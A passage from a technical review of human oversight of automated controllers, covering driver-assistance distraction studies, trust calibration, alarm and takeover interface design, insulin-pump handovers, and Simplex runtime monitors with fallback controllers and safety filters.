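Cars provide better evidence about what people do over weeks of ordinary use. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) that compared manual driving with Level 2 assistance, with 1,482 participants in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the assistance was on, but their mental workload did not differ significantly. This may be because supervising takes effort of its own, or because drivers spend the spare effort on something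 else, such as their phones.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) tracked this behaviour over time in *Rinse and repeat*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. Cameras recorded the drivers, and analysts noted when they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. The figures below show the percentage of driving time on motorway-type roads that drivers spent on these activities, with and without Volvo's Pilot Assist. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because the cars received two software updates during the project.

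| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before both updates | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B, between the updates | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C, after both updates | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

At first, drivers in groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. In the second fortnight, their distraction while using it more than tripled. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. Complacency seems to have developed slowly in groups A and B and almost immediately in group C.

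The figures for groups A and B are based on very little use of the system. In the second fortnight, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined 0.6 hours. A quarter of that is about nine minutes, and one distracted driver could account for much of it. Group A's total was one hour, and its rise in overall distraction was not statistically significant. Group C used the system for nearly 26 hours over the month, so its high figure is the most reliable of the three.

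IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but over the full month the table clearly shows this only for group C. Weighted by hours driven, distraction was about 11% with the system and 14% without it in group A, about 11% and 12% in group B, and 32% and 17% in group C. The case against partial automation therefore rests on the trend in distraction in groups A and B and its level in group C.

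Many drivers also admit to overreliance. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of about 600 owners who regularly use one of three Level 2 systems, all of which require the driver to supervise. According to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*, 53% of those who used General Motors' Super Cruise were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. This gap suggests that overreliance is not a fixed human weakness, although the three brands may also attract different buyers.

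The effect of this inattention on safety is less clear. Crash records and insurance data offer little evidence that partial automation prevents collisions, according to IIHS (2024), whose president compares it to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats. The assistance may prevent about as many crashes as the distraction causes, or both effects may be small, and total crash counts cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

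Cars with no supervising driver have done much better. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo designed these cars to operate without a driver, so the result doesn't show that a Level 2 car, which still depends on its driver, would be safer if the driver stopped supervising it.

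### Trust that matches the controller

In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. They called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on automation where it will fail, and too little leads them to reject help they need. Lee and See used the term resolution for how finely trust follows changes in capability.

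Suppose a car's lane-keeping system handles 99.99% of ordinary motorway bends but only 98% of bends in roadworks, and that one bend in 20 is in roadworks. Its overall success rate is 99.89%, so a driver who expects it to handle 99.9% of bends is nearly right on average. In roadworks, however, that driver expects one failure in 1,000 bends when the actual rate is 20 in 1,000. The driver's trust is well calibrated overall, but its resolution is too poor to be useful in roadworks, where failures are most likely.

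Drivers learn a controller's failure rate slowly from ordinary experience. If a controller fails once in 10,000 situations, a driver who has been through 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of having seen no failure. If it fails once in 1,000, the chance is still 37%. A driver who has seen no failures therefore has little evidence of which of the two controllers is in the car. A software update can also change the failure rate suddenly, without changing anything the driver can see.

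People judge each other's abilities partly by thinking about difficulty. They assume that someone who drives well in heavy rain can also manage on a dry road. This works because human drivers find roughly the same things hard. A neural network may rely on different cues, so it can cope with heavy rain and then miss a lorry parked in bright sunshine. Similarly, the cars in some of Wang and Zhou's clips missed or misjudged vehicles in plain view.

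In a hypothetical example, a driver meets 10,000 situations, of which 1,000 look difficult, and the car fails in ten. The driver, reasonably, watches closely only when a situation looks difficult. If eight of the ten failures occur in difficult-looking situations, the driver is watching for 80% of them. If failures are unrelated to apparent difficulty, only one of the ten would be expected to occur there, and the driver would be watching for 10%. Real controllers are probably somewhere in between, since fog and glare make it harder for cameras as well as people to see, but the driver can't tell where in that range a particular controller falls.

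Smooth behaviour may mislead people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on people who supervise AI software, such as programs that write code. Some users took fluent wording or citations as a sign that an answer was right. Experienced programmers assumed that an AI agent would do what its plan described. A robot that moves gracefully might inspire the same misplaced trust, although its mistakes are easier to see than an error in a long document.

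Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the critical thinking that supervision needs. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to office work. Their evidence about learned systems comes mostly from text and code, so it applies to pumps and plants only by analogy.

### Overriding a controller that is right

People can also rely on a controller too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this with skill and status. Monitoring is boring but carries responsibility, and it gives operators no chance to maintain the skills they would need in an emergency. Running the process manually may have given those operators the practice that Bainbridge recommends, though the managers evidently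 thought it cost too much.

The wearer of an insulin pump can override a controller that is working correctly, for reasons that seem good. Suppose the wearer's glucose is 220 mg/dL after dinner has been fully absorbed, and the controller has already given 2.5 units of insulin that have yet to take effect. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, so those units should bring it down to 120. The wearer sees only a high reading that doesn't seem to be falling, and adds 1.5 units by hand. The four units together would bring glucose down to 60, which is too low. The pump can cut the background insulin, but it cannot remove the extra dose.

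### When stepping in does more harm than good

Oversight helps only if the harm people avert by catching faults exceeds the harm they cause by intervening when nothing is wrong. For an average situation, the condition is

p · c · H > (1 − p) · w · h

Here p is the controller's fault rate, c is the share of faults the person catches in time, and H is the harm averted by each catch. The variable w is the share of fault-free situations in which the person wrongly intervenes, and h is the harm each such intervention causes.

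Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a fault, the person catches 80% of faults, and a missed fault does as much harm as a needless intervention (H = h). Then w, the rate of wrongful interventions in sound situations, must stay below about 0.008%, or one in 12,500. If a missed fault is 100 times worse than a needless intervention, the limit rises to about 0.8%, or one in 125.

An insulin pump that issues 288 commands a day would have a fault about every 35 days at this rate, if each command counts as a situation. If a wrongful override were as harmful as a missed fault, the wearer could make one every 43 days before overriding did more harm than good. If a missed fault were 100 times as harmful, two wrongful overrides a day would still be acceptable. The same nervous wearer could therefore reduce safety in the first case and improve it in the second.

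| Fault rate | Share caught | Limit with equal harms | Limit if a missed fault is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 0.0008% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Better controllers make the overseer's job harder. If engineers cut the fault rate tenfold, the overseer can make only a tenth as many unnecessary interventions before oversight stops being worthwhile, and has only a tenth as many faults to learn from. If the overseer has also stopped watching and catches 20% of faults instead of 80%, the acceptable number of unnecessary interventions falls by another factor of four.

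Telling operators to be more careful doesn't necessarily help, because those who intervene at the slightest doubt catch more faults but also intervene needlessly more often. Suppose one in 10,000 situations involves a fault, and a missed fault causes 100 units of harm while a needless intervention causes one. Over 10,000 situations, a cautious operator who catches 95% of faults and wrongly intervenes 2% of the time averts 95 units of harm on average and causes 200. A relaxed operator who catches 60% and wrongly intervenes 0.1% of the time averts 60 and causes 10. The relaxed operator is the better overseer here, but the cautious one would be better if a missed fault caused 1,000 units of harm.

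At the 0.8% limit, a person makes about 100 needless interventions for every useful one. Intervening is still worth it at any ratio below that, but in the person's experience, the controller is nearly always right when the two disagree. Most people would respond by no longer intervening, so a sensible response to experience can turn into overreliance.

The formula is hard to apply because w is hard to measure. After a driver brakes, nobody can observe what the car would have done otherwise. A manufacturer can replay the recording through the controller in simulation, which helps if the simulated traffic responds realistically.

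### Whether training and warnings are enough

The Volvo study offers some support for training. Every driver had a session of about 90 minutes with a researcher, which stressed the system's limits for groups A and B and its benefits for group C. Groups A and B began with less distraction under Pilot Assist than in manual driving, while group C began with twice as much. But group C also had newer software and longer motorway commutes, and used the system far more, so the training may not have caused the difference. Any effect it did have was gone by the second fortnight.

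The effects of training may last longer if it includes failures. The Berlin team cites earlier research showing that people worked with a system differently after experiencing an automation failure during training. None of the 18 experiments the team pooled used such training, so well-prepared operators may recover better than the participants, who recovered poorly. The results may be about right for drivers who have only skimmed the car's manual.

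Warnings change behaviour. IIHS describes a second study, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds. The rate at which warnings escalated to a more urgent stage fell by 64% between the first week and the fourth. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, called escalating reminders "very effective" at changing drivers' behaviour.

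The drivers had learned how to meet the car's monitoring requirements. The rate of initial reminders rose by 26% over the same period. Around each alert, drivers spent more of the time looking away, doing other things or with both hands off the wheel, and they took their hands off again sooner once the alert stopped. Shorter lapses are probably safer than long ones, but IIHS acknowledges that the overall effect on safety is hard to measure. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car went through every warning and locked the driver out of Autopilot, so some people hardly respond to warnings at all.

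A different approach is to leave the driver something to do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports on a survey about cars that let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Their owners were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. That fits the Berlin team's advice to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But the survey covers only what drivers said they would do, and the recordings from Boston show that habits can change within two weeks.

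## Interfaces for watching, warning and taking over

The interface is the set of displays, alarms and controls through which a person follows and corrects a controller. Training fades, and drivers learn to satisfy a warning system without watching the road, but the interface is there every time a person has to act. Its design affects how quickly they can notice a failure, understand it and respond in the little time they have.

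### What the overseer has to find out

Suppose an alarm indicates that the temperature in a distillation column is falling. Before acting, the operator needs to know who is in control, because if a colleague has already switched the steam valve to manual, both may correct the same fault. If the controller is in charge, the operator needs to know what it is about to do, since it may already be opening the valve. The operator also needs to see how close the valve is to its 70% limit, to judge whether the controller can still compensate. The interface should show what has failed, because extra steam is needed if the heater is clogged but not if the thermometer is reading too low. It should also show which actions are available and how long they will remain useful.

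Some controllers cannot supply all of this. A controller that forecasts the process can display its forecast, but a robot policy that plans only half a second ahead has nothing useful to show a person.

The display should show measurements as well as commands. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the British safety regulator's report on a 1994 accident in Wales, lists among the failings a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. A screen that shows only the commanded position will be wrong in the same way whenever a valve sticks.

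Showing the distance to a limit can also expose a fault that the controller is compensating for. In the earlier example of deposits in the heater, if the valve opened steadily over the week, an alarm set at a valve position of 65% would sound 42 hours before the temperature began to fall.

### Disregarding, overriding, reversing and stopping

The draft European standard on human oversight covers four kinds of intervention. These are harder to tell apart when the system is an embedded controller than when it displays recommendations on a screen.

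| Intervention | What the person does | After a physical command has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Declines to follow an output | Too late, since this works only for advice or a command that awaits approval |
| Override | Substitutes another command | Works from the next command onward |
| Reverse | Undoes the output | Sometimes possible for the actuator, rarely for its effect |
| Stop | Ends automatic control | Prevents further commands, but earlier ones keep working |

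An "undo" button on a steam valve controller or an insulin pump would mislead users, because neither device can quickly reverse the effects of its actions. An operator can close the valve in seconds, but the column may take an hour to cool. Sugar counteracts a dose of insulin, but eating it is a new action with its own delay and risk of error.

An override also lets a person's mistakes take effect. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a car that crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. US investigators found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode the driving assistance. The pedal sensor gives the same reading for a full press whether the driver meant to accelerate or pressed the wrong pedal.

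Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues for a further option, a temporary intervention that ends by itself. The example is a lorry's emergency-brake assistant, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway close in front. Some drivers therefore switch it off and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann's button would pause the assistant for a preset time, after which it would resume and signal that it was back on. During a 60-second pause, a lorry at 80 km/h would travel 1.3 kilometres without the assistant, whereas a driver who forgot to switch it back on might go without it for a whole shift. If drivers press the button at every slip road, engineers should change the assistant.

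The idea is sensible but largely untested. Herrmann knows of individual functions that work this way, such as the party mode on a heating system, but doesn't know of a complete interface built on the principle.

### Alarms that someone can act on

According to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. A message that needs no response should go in the log instead.

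Lead time and false alarms pull against each other. Suppose a column's temperature normally varies around 105 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, becomes dangerous at 110 °C, and rises by 0.2 °C a minute when a certain fault occurs. An operator who needs 15 minutes must hear the alarm at 107 °C. With one reading a minute, ordinary variation would cross that line about 33 times a day. If the alarm waits for three high readings in a row, false alarms drop to about one in two months, but the warning comes two minutes later. To win those minutes back, the engineer has to lower the threshold to 106.6 °C, and the false alarms rise to one every four days. (This treats the readings as independent. Real ones resemble their neighbours, so the true rate would be higher.)

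A control room has hundreds of such alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes, stable plant | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
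| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms active for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA, IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | Over 20 |
| Low, medium and high priority | About 80%, 15% and 5% | No figure |

The target of one alarm in ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Floods that take up one per cent of a month still add up to about seven hours. Alarm priorities matter most during those hours, because an operator who cannot answer every alarm has to know which to answer first.

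These figures come from the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of the EEMUA guide. ISA, the society that publishes ISA-18.2, still bases its technical reports on the 2016 version. A fourth edition of the EEMUA guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced the third.

Plants have far exceeded recommended alarm rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. Before the Milford Haven explosion, lightning upset the process, and several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

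A learned controller could itself cause an alarm flood. If it shuts down and 40 measurements then drift out of range, the operator needs one high-priority alarm that reports the shutdown and the valve positions the controller left, with lower-priority alarms for the 40 measurements.

### Alarms that wearers ignore

Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes for *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*. People who used automated insulin delivery reported more frequent alarms than those who used only a glucose sensor, even though automated delivery keeps glucose in range more of the time. Of the 515 who used automated delivery, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of the 244 who used only a sensor. In the automated group, 36% often or always ignored alarms, compared with 20% of the sensor group.

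Only 18% of the people invited replied, and a one-time survey cannot show that automation caused the difference. But a pump does add causes for alarms, such as a blocked tube or an empty reservoir. Most users of automated delivery (60%) still found the alarms often or always helpful, so people who ignore alarms do not necessarily think them worthless.

Wearers can also respond when they shouldn't. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, an older review, describes people who eat after a low-glucose warning even though the pump has already suspended insulin, and whose glucose then goes too high. In the survey by Everett and colleagues, 34% of users of automated systems said they often or always overcorrected lows. If the alarm displayed "insulin stopped 12 minutes ago", the wearer would at least know that the controller had begun to act.

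### Showing that the controller is unsure

A display of the controller's uncertainty could prepare people before an alarm becomes necessary. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, in *Automation Transparency*, tested one on 34 people in a mock-up car. For 20 minutes the simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour, through fog of varying density, while the participants searched for shapes on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel also showed the car's uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat that rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. In the thickest fog, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

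| Average result | With heartbeat | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time until the driver's first input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Drivers with the heartbeat seem to have done better because they already knew more about the traffic, as their answers to questions during the drive suggest, rather than because they reacted faster. Following the heartbeat also took effort. Before the request, these drivers spent about 12% of the time looking at the display, and they solved fewer search tasks even in clear air.

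The heartbeat was also an unusually good guide because it followed the fog, and the only failure came when the fog was thickest. A network's estimate of its own confidence may be high even in an unfamiliar scene where the network fails. In another task, where people used automated advice to pick the best uninhabited vehicle for a job, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that making the automation more transparent improved their accuracy, but stating its confidence did not.

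*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) cites research in which drivers trusted the car less when it displayed low confidence. This loss of trust is a drawback only if the car was handling the situation adequately.

### Failures without a warning, and explanations

An uncertainty display doesn't help when the controller misses a hazard and its uncertainty estimate stays low. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator, each with six such failures. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind an advertising board. Depending on their group, drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, its planned path, both, or neither, projected on the road ahead. When the car failed, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran straight through it.

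The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.6 points compared with no display (answers ranged from 2.3 to 7). The planned path did not raise those ratings, but it raised trust by about 16 points (answers ranged from 0 to 91), even though drivers gave each rating just after the car had failed. The path was shown as a smooth green line, which apparently reassured drivers more than it alarmed them, even when it led towards a pedestrian.

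Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures. Darkness and hidden hazards significantly affected how often they did so, but the type of display did not. The experiment was small, and Wang and colleagues calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. A further analysis suggested that displays help by raising drivers' awareness, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

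Explanations of why a model acted as it did face a tighter limit, because people read about four words a second. A 12-word explanation takes three seconds, which is longer than the average driver needs for the whole takeover. In the earlier example of the lorry on a dry road, the driver had 0.9 seconds to spare, enough to read three or four words, so an instruction such as "brake now" would be more useful than an explanation.

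Explanations suit people who have minutes or days, such as a pump wearer with 20 minutes before harm or an engineer reading logs. Someone with seconds can use only what they learned beforehand or can see at a glance. Herrmann defends explanations with the case of a self-parking car that is about to roll over the soil around a tree, where the driver should know whether a camera is dirty or the software ignores tree beds. The driver can stop the car without knowing either, but the cause matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to clean the camera or park by hand in that street from now on.

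### Requests in stages and through several senses

A car can give drivers more time to understand a situation by alerting them before it requests a takeover. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) reports an online simulation in which some takeover requests followed a preparatory alert. The 60 participants rated those requests higher for notice time, preparedness and effectiveness. The alert helped only modestly with switching away from an absorbing task. These results are mostly opinions from people at a computer, so they don't show whether drivers would brake in time.

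A request should also reach people who are looking elsewhere. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers responded sooner to requests they could hear or feel than to purely visual ones. Using two senses also gives some redundancy. A driver who misses one sound in ten and one seat vibration in ten would miss both once in a hundred requests if the causes were unrelated, but some causes, such as sleep, can make a driver miss both.

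### Two pairs of hands on one wheel

Handing over control all at once is not the only possibility. In shared control, person and machine act through the same wheel or lever, and the driver can feel the machine's steering without looking at a display. One simple scheme blends their steering angles:

δ = α·δ(driver) + (1 − α)·δ(machine)

Here δ is the wheels' steering angle, and α is the driver's share of control, which might rise steadily from 0 to 1 over three seconds. After one second, α is one third, so if the driver steers 9 degrees while the machine steers straight ahead, the wheels turn 3 degrees. This softens a clumsy first movement on an empty road, but it also weakens a correct swerve around an obstacle.

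Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a shared-control handover with 32 drivers in a simulator. Shared control improved safety overall, especially when the reason for the handover was unrelated to the driving situation. When another vehicle braked suddenly, shared control widened the differences between drivers, mainly because some found it mentally demanding. It therefore looks better suited to planned handovers than to emergencies, though one experiment of this size is weak evidence.

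### Watching the person who watches

A sleeping driver may miss a request to take over, so many cars monitor attention. A steering-torque sensor measures the twisting force on the wheel, which may come from a hand or from a weight the driver has hung on one side. An alert driver whose hands rest evenly on the wheel may produce too little twisting force and get a warning anyway.

A camera can estimate where the head and eyes point and whether the eyelids are closing. It misses a driver who stares at the road while thinking about work, and sunglasses may hide the eyes. Torque sensing is no use in cars that allow hands-free driving, which is now common. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers took five years to cover 1 billion hands-free miles with Ford's system.

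Drivers adapt to whatever the monitor measures. If a camera triggers a warning after three seconds with the eyes off the road, a driver can avoid it by repeatedly looking at a phone for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second. Their eyes are then off the road 83% of the time, and at 30 metres per second the car covers 75 metres during each look at the phone. A rule that adds up the time spent looking away in the last 30 seconds would catch this pattern. Drivers can develop a similar routine with a torque sensor that requires a tug every 15 seconds, and in the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, people learned to take their hands off again sooner after each alert.

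Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a lawmaker called in September for the US road-safety agency to address misuse of the company's driving assistance. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey in which transport specialists ranked such misuse and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks. The ranking is expert opinion, not crash data, but it fits what the cameras in Boston recorded.

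### A takeover protocol

A handover should tell the person the current state, the hazard, the task in progress, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left, according to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*. The survey also calls for an explicit transfer that leaves a record, since otherwise each side may expect the other to act. A protocol along these lines could run as follows:

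1. The controller detects that it is nearing a limit and estimates how long it can safely continue.
2. It sounds the request and displays the reason, the time left and the action it needs, in a few words.
3. It keeps control while it waits, and the display continues to show this.
4. The person accepts with a deliberate action that a bump or a half-asleep tap would not produce, such as pressing two buttons on the wheel at once.
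5. The machine checks for signs of readiness, such as hands on the wheel and eyes on the road.
6. It releases control and marks the change with a distinct sound and a new display.
7. It logs the times, the reason, the information it gave and whether the person accepted.
8. If nobody accepts in time, it starts its fallback and announces that it has done so.

Pilots who share a cockpit use a similar routine to hand over control by voice. One offers control, the other says they have it, and the first confirms.

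An emergency may not leave time to confirm a takeover. A driver with 0.9 seconds to spare cannot take a full second to press two buttons, so pressing the brake has to work immediately. The machine still needs a threshold to filter out accidental contact. In their simulator, Wang and colleagues counted a takeover once the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10% of its travel.

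A driver who brakes hard has not necessarily taken over the steering. If the car stops steering as soon as the driver touches the brake pedal, it may drift out of its lane while the driver believes it is still steering. A safer design lets the driver brake immediately but has the car keep steering until the driver turns the wheel or completes the confirmation.

### One light, one button and a phone

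Many edge devices have no room for these interfaces. An insulin pump worn on the skin, for example, might have only one light and one button, with a phone app providing the rest of the interface.

The pump's light should show, above all, who is in control. A short flash every ten seconds could mean that the controller is adjusting the insulin, a steady light that the wearer has paused it, and rapid flashing that the pump needs attention. Flash patterns work for colour-blind wearers, who may not be able to tell red from green. An unlit light must never mean that all is well, because the light is also off when the battery is dead. Clothing will often cover the light, so the phone has to wake the wearer when the pump needs attention.

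The button should have only one function, because using it both to accept a handover and to stop insulin could cause mode confusion. Holding it for three seconds could pause insulin for 30 minutes (six commands), after which the pump would resume delivery and signal that it had done so. A permanent stop would be riskier, since a wearer who forgot about it could go all night without insulin. The button must also work even if the phone fails.

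The app can show the glucose forecast, the insulin still taking effect and anything the controller has already done about a problem. It should also show when it last received data from the pump. If the connection dropped 20 minutes ago, the phone has missed four commands, and a screen that still reads "automatic" may be wrong.

Suppose the sensor readings become erratic at 2:40 a.m., and the controller's forecast is reliable for another 20 minutes. The phone sounds an alarm and prompts the wearer for a finger-prick glucose reading. Entering the reading confirms that the wearer is awake and taking over, because a sleeper can silence an alarm with one tap but cannot easily prick a finger, read a meter and type the result. The app then shows that the wearer is in charge of dosing until the sensor recovers, and the light changes from flashing to steady.

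If no number arrives within ten minutes, the app alerts a second person. This may be a partner sharing the wearer's bed, whom night alarms often disturb more than the wearer. The message must therefore make sense to someone who has never operated the pump. After 20 minutes without an answer, the pump switches to its fallback mode by itself. If the phone is already dead when the pump requests a handover, nobody can accept it, so the pump should switch immediately.

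## Automatic monitors, fallback controllers and safe states

When nobody accepts a takeover request, or a failure leaves no time for one, software has to make the machine safe by itself. This requires a runtime monitor, which checks the learned controller during operation and can block or replace its commands, and a simpler fallback controller, which engineers have assured separately. The fallback controller has to bring the machine to a safe state, a condition the machine can maintain with acceptable risk.

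*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed the student three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger but could not move the student's controls.

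### How the Simplex architecture works

Many such systems follow the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can prove safe with a simple one that engineers can analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit the idea to Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. In each cycle of the control loop:

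1. The learned controller computes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes to the actuator. If not, the fallback controller's command goes instead.
5. Once the machine is well clear of danger, the learned controller may resume.

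Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, and the fallback controller keeps the machine within these states, so the machine stays safe whatever the network outputs. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand the network, and Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the learned controller.

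The fallback controller can do a much smaller job than the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a delivery robot's learned policy might navigate a crowded pavement, while its fallback controller only brakes.

### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on. A machine can be within its limits but outside this set. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet but can no longer stop in time.

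For a vehicle whose fallback controller only brakes, the condition is

d ≥ vT + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, a the braking deceleration and T the delay before the brakes act. At a speed of 10 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², braking takes 10 metres. An automatic system with a delay of 0.1 seconds adds one metre, so it needs 11. A person who takes 2.5 seconds, close to the average in the driving experiments, adds 25 metres and needs 35.

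The same condition limits speed. If visibility is only 20 metres, the vehicle can safely travel at up to 49 km/h with the automatic fallback but only 23 km/h with the human one.

The monitor has to check where the next command would leave the vehicle. With a 50-millisecond loop, the vehicle covers half a metre per command. At 11.3 metres it is still inside the recoverable set, but another command to hold its speed would bring it to 10.8 metres, outside the set, so the monitor has to brake now.

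The calculation also requires the right value of a. If the road is wet and the vehicle can only slow at 3 m/s², it needs 17.7 metres to stop. A monitor that still waits until 11 metres would let the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 23 km/h.

### A monitor on a small board

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system for a Furuta pendulum, a rod that balances upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The learned controller was a network with only 769 parameters. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds, and the team approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid:

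xᵀPx < 1

P is a 4 × 4 matrix that determines the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the rod is upright and still, and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1. Without the gap between these two thresholds, the two controllers could alternate many times a second.

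Both controllers ran on one chip, which the team divided into two isolated parts. The network ran under Linux on three processor cores. The monitor, the fallback controller and the connections to the sensors and motor ran on a fourth core, under an operating system built for precise timing. In 10,000 samples, computing the index never took more than 0.4 microseconds, while the round trip through the network took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. The loop period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest round trip left a margin of only 0.02 milliseconds. The monitor therefore also checked that the network's command was fresh, so that it could switch to the fallback controller if Linux missed a deadline.

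When someone pushed the rod hard, the fallback controller steadied it, and then the network resumed control. However, this monitor checked only the current state, not the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out to save time and memory, arguing that the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate and the problem never arose in their tests. That is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a manufacturer could not rely on it for a machine that can hurt someone.

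An ellipsoid works when four numbers describe the machine. For more complicated machines, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre in every cycle. It accepts the learned controller's command only if the simulated manoeuvre stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If the monitor cannot find such a manoeuvre, the machine carries out the last one that met these conditions. This takes more computing power, and the simulation becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre lasts. Auto GCAS similarly compares its projected pull-up with a map of the terrain. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three newer methods that also rely on a backup controller.

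### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the whole command, which can be abrupt. A safety filter instead looks for the command closest to the learned controller's that still meets a safety condition. The usual condition comes from a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The filter lets the margin h shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so h never falls below zero. The constant γ sets how conservative this limit is.

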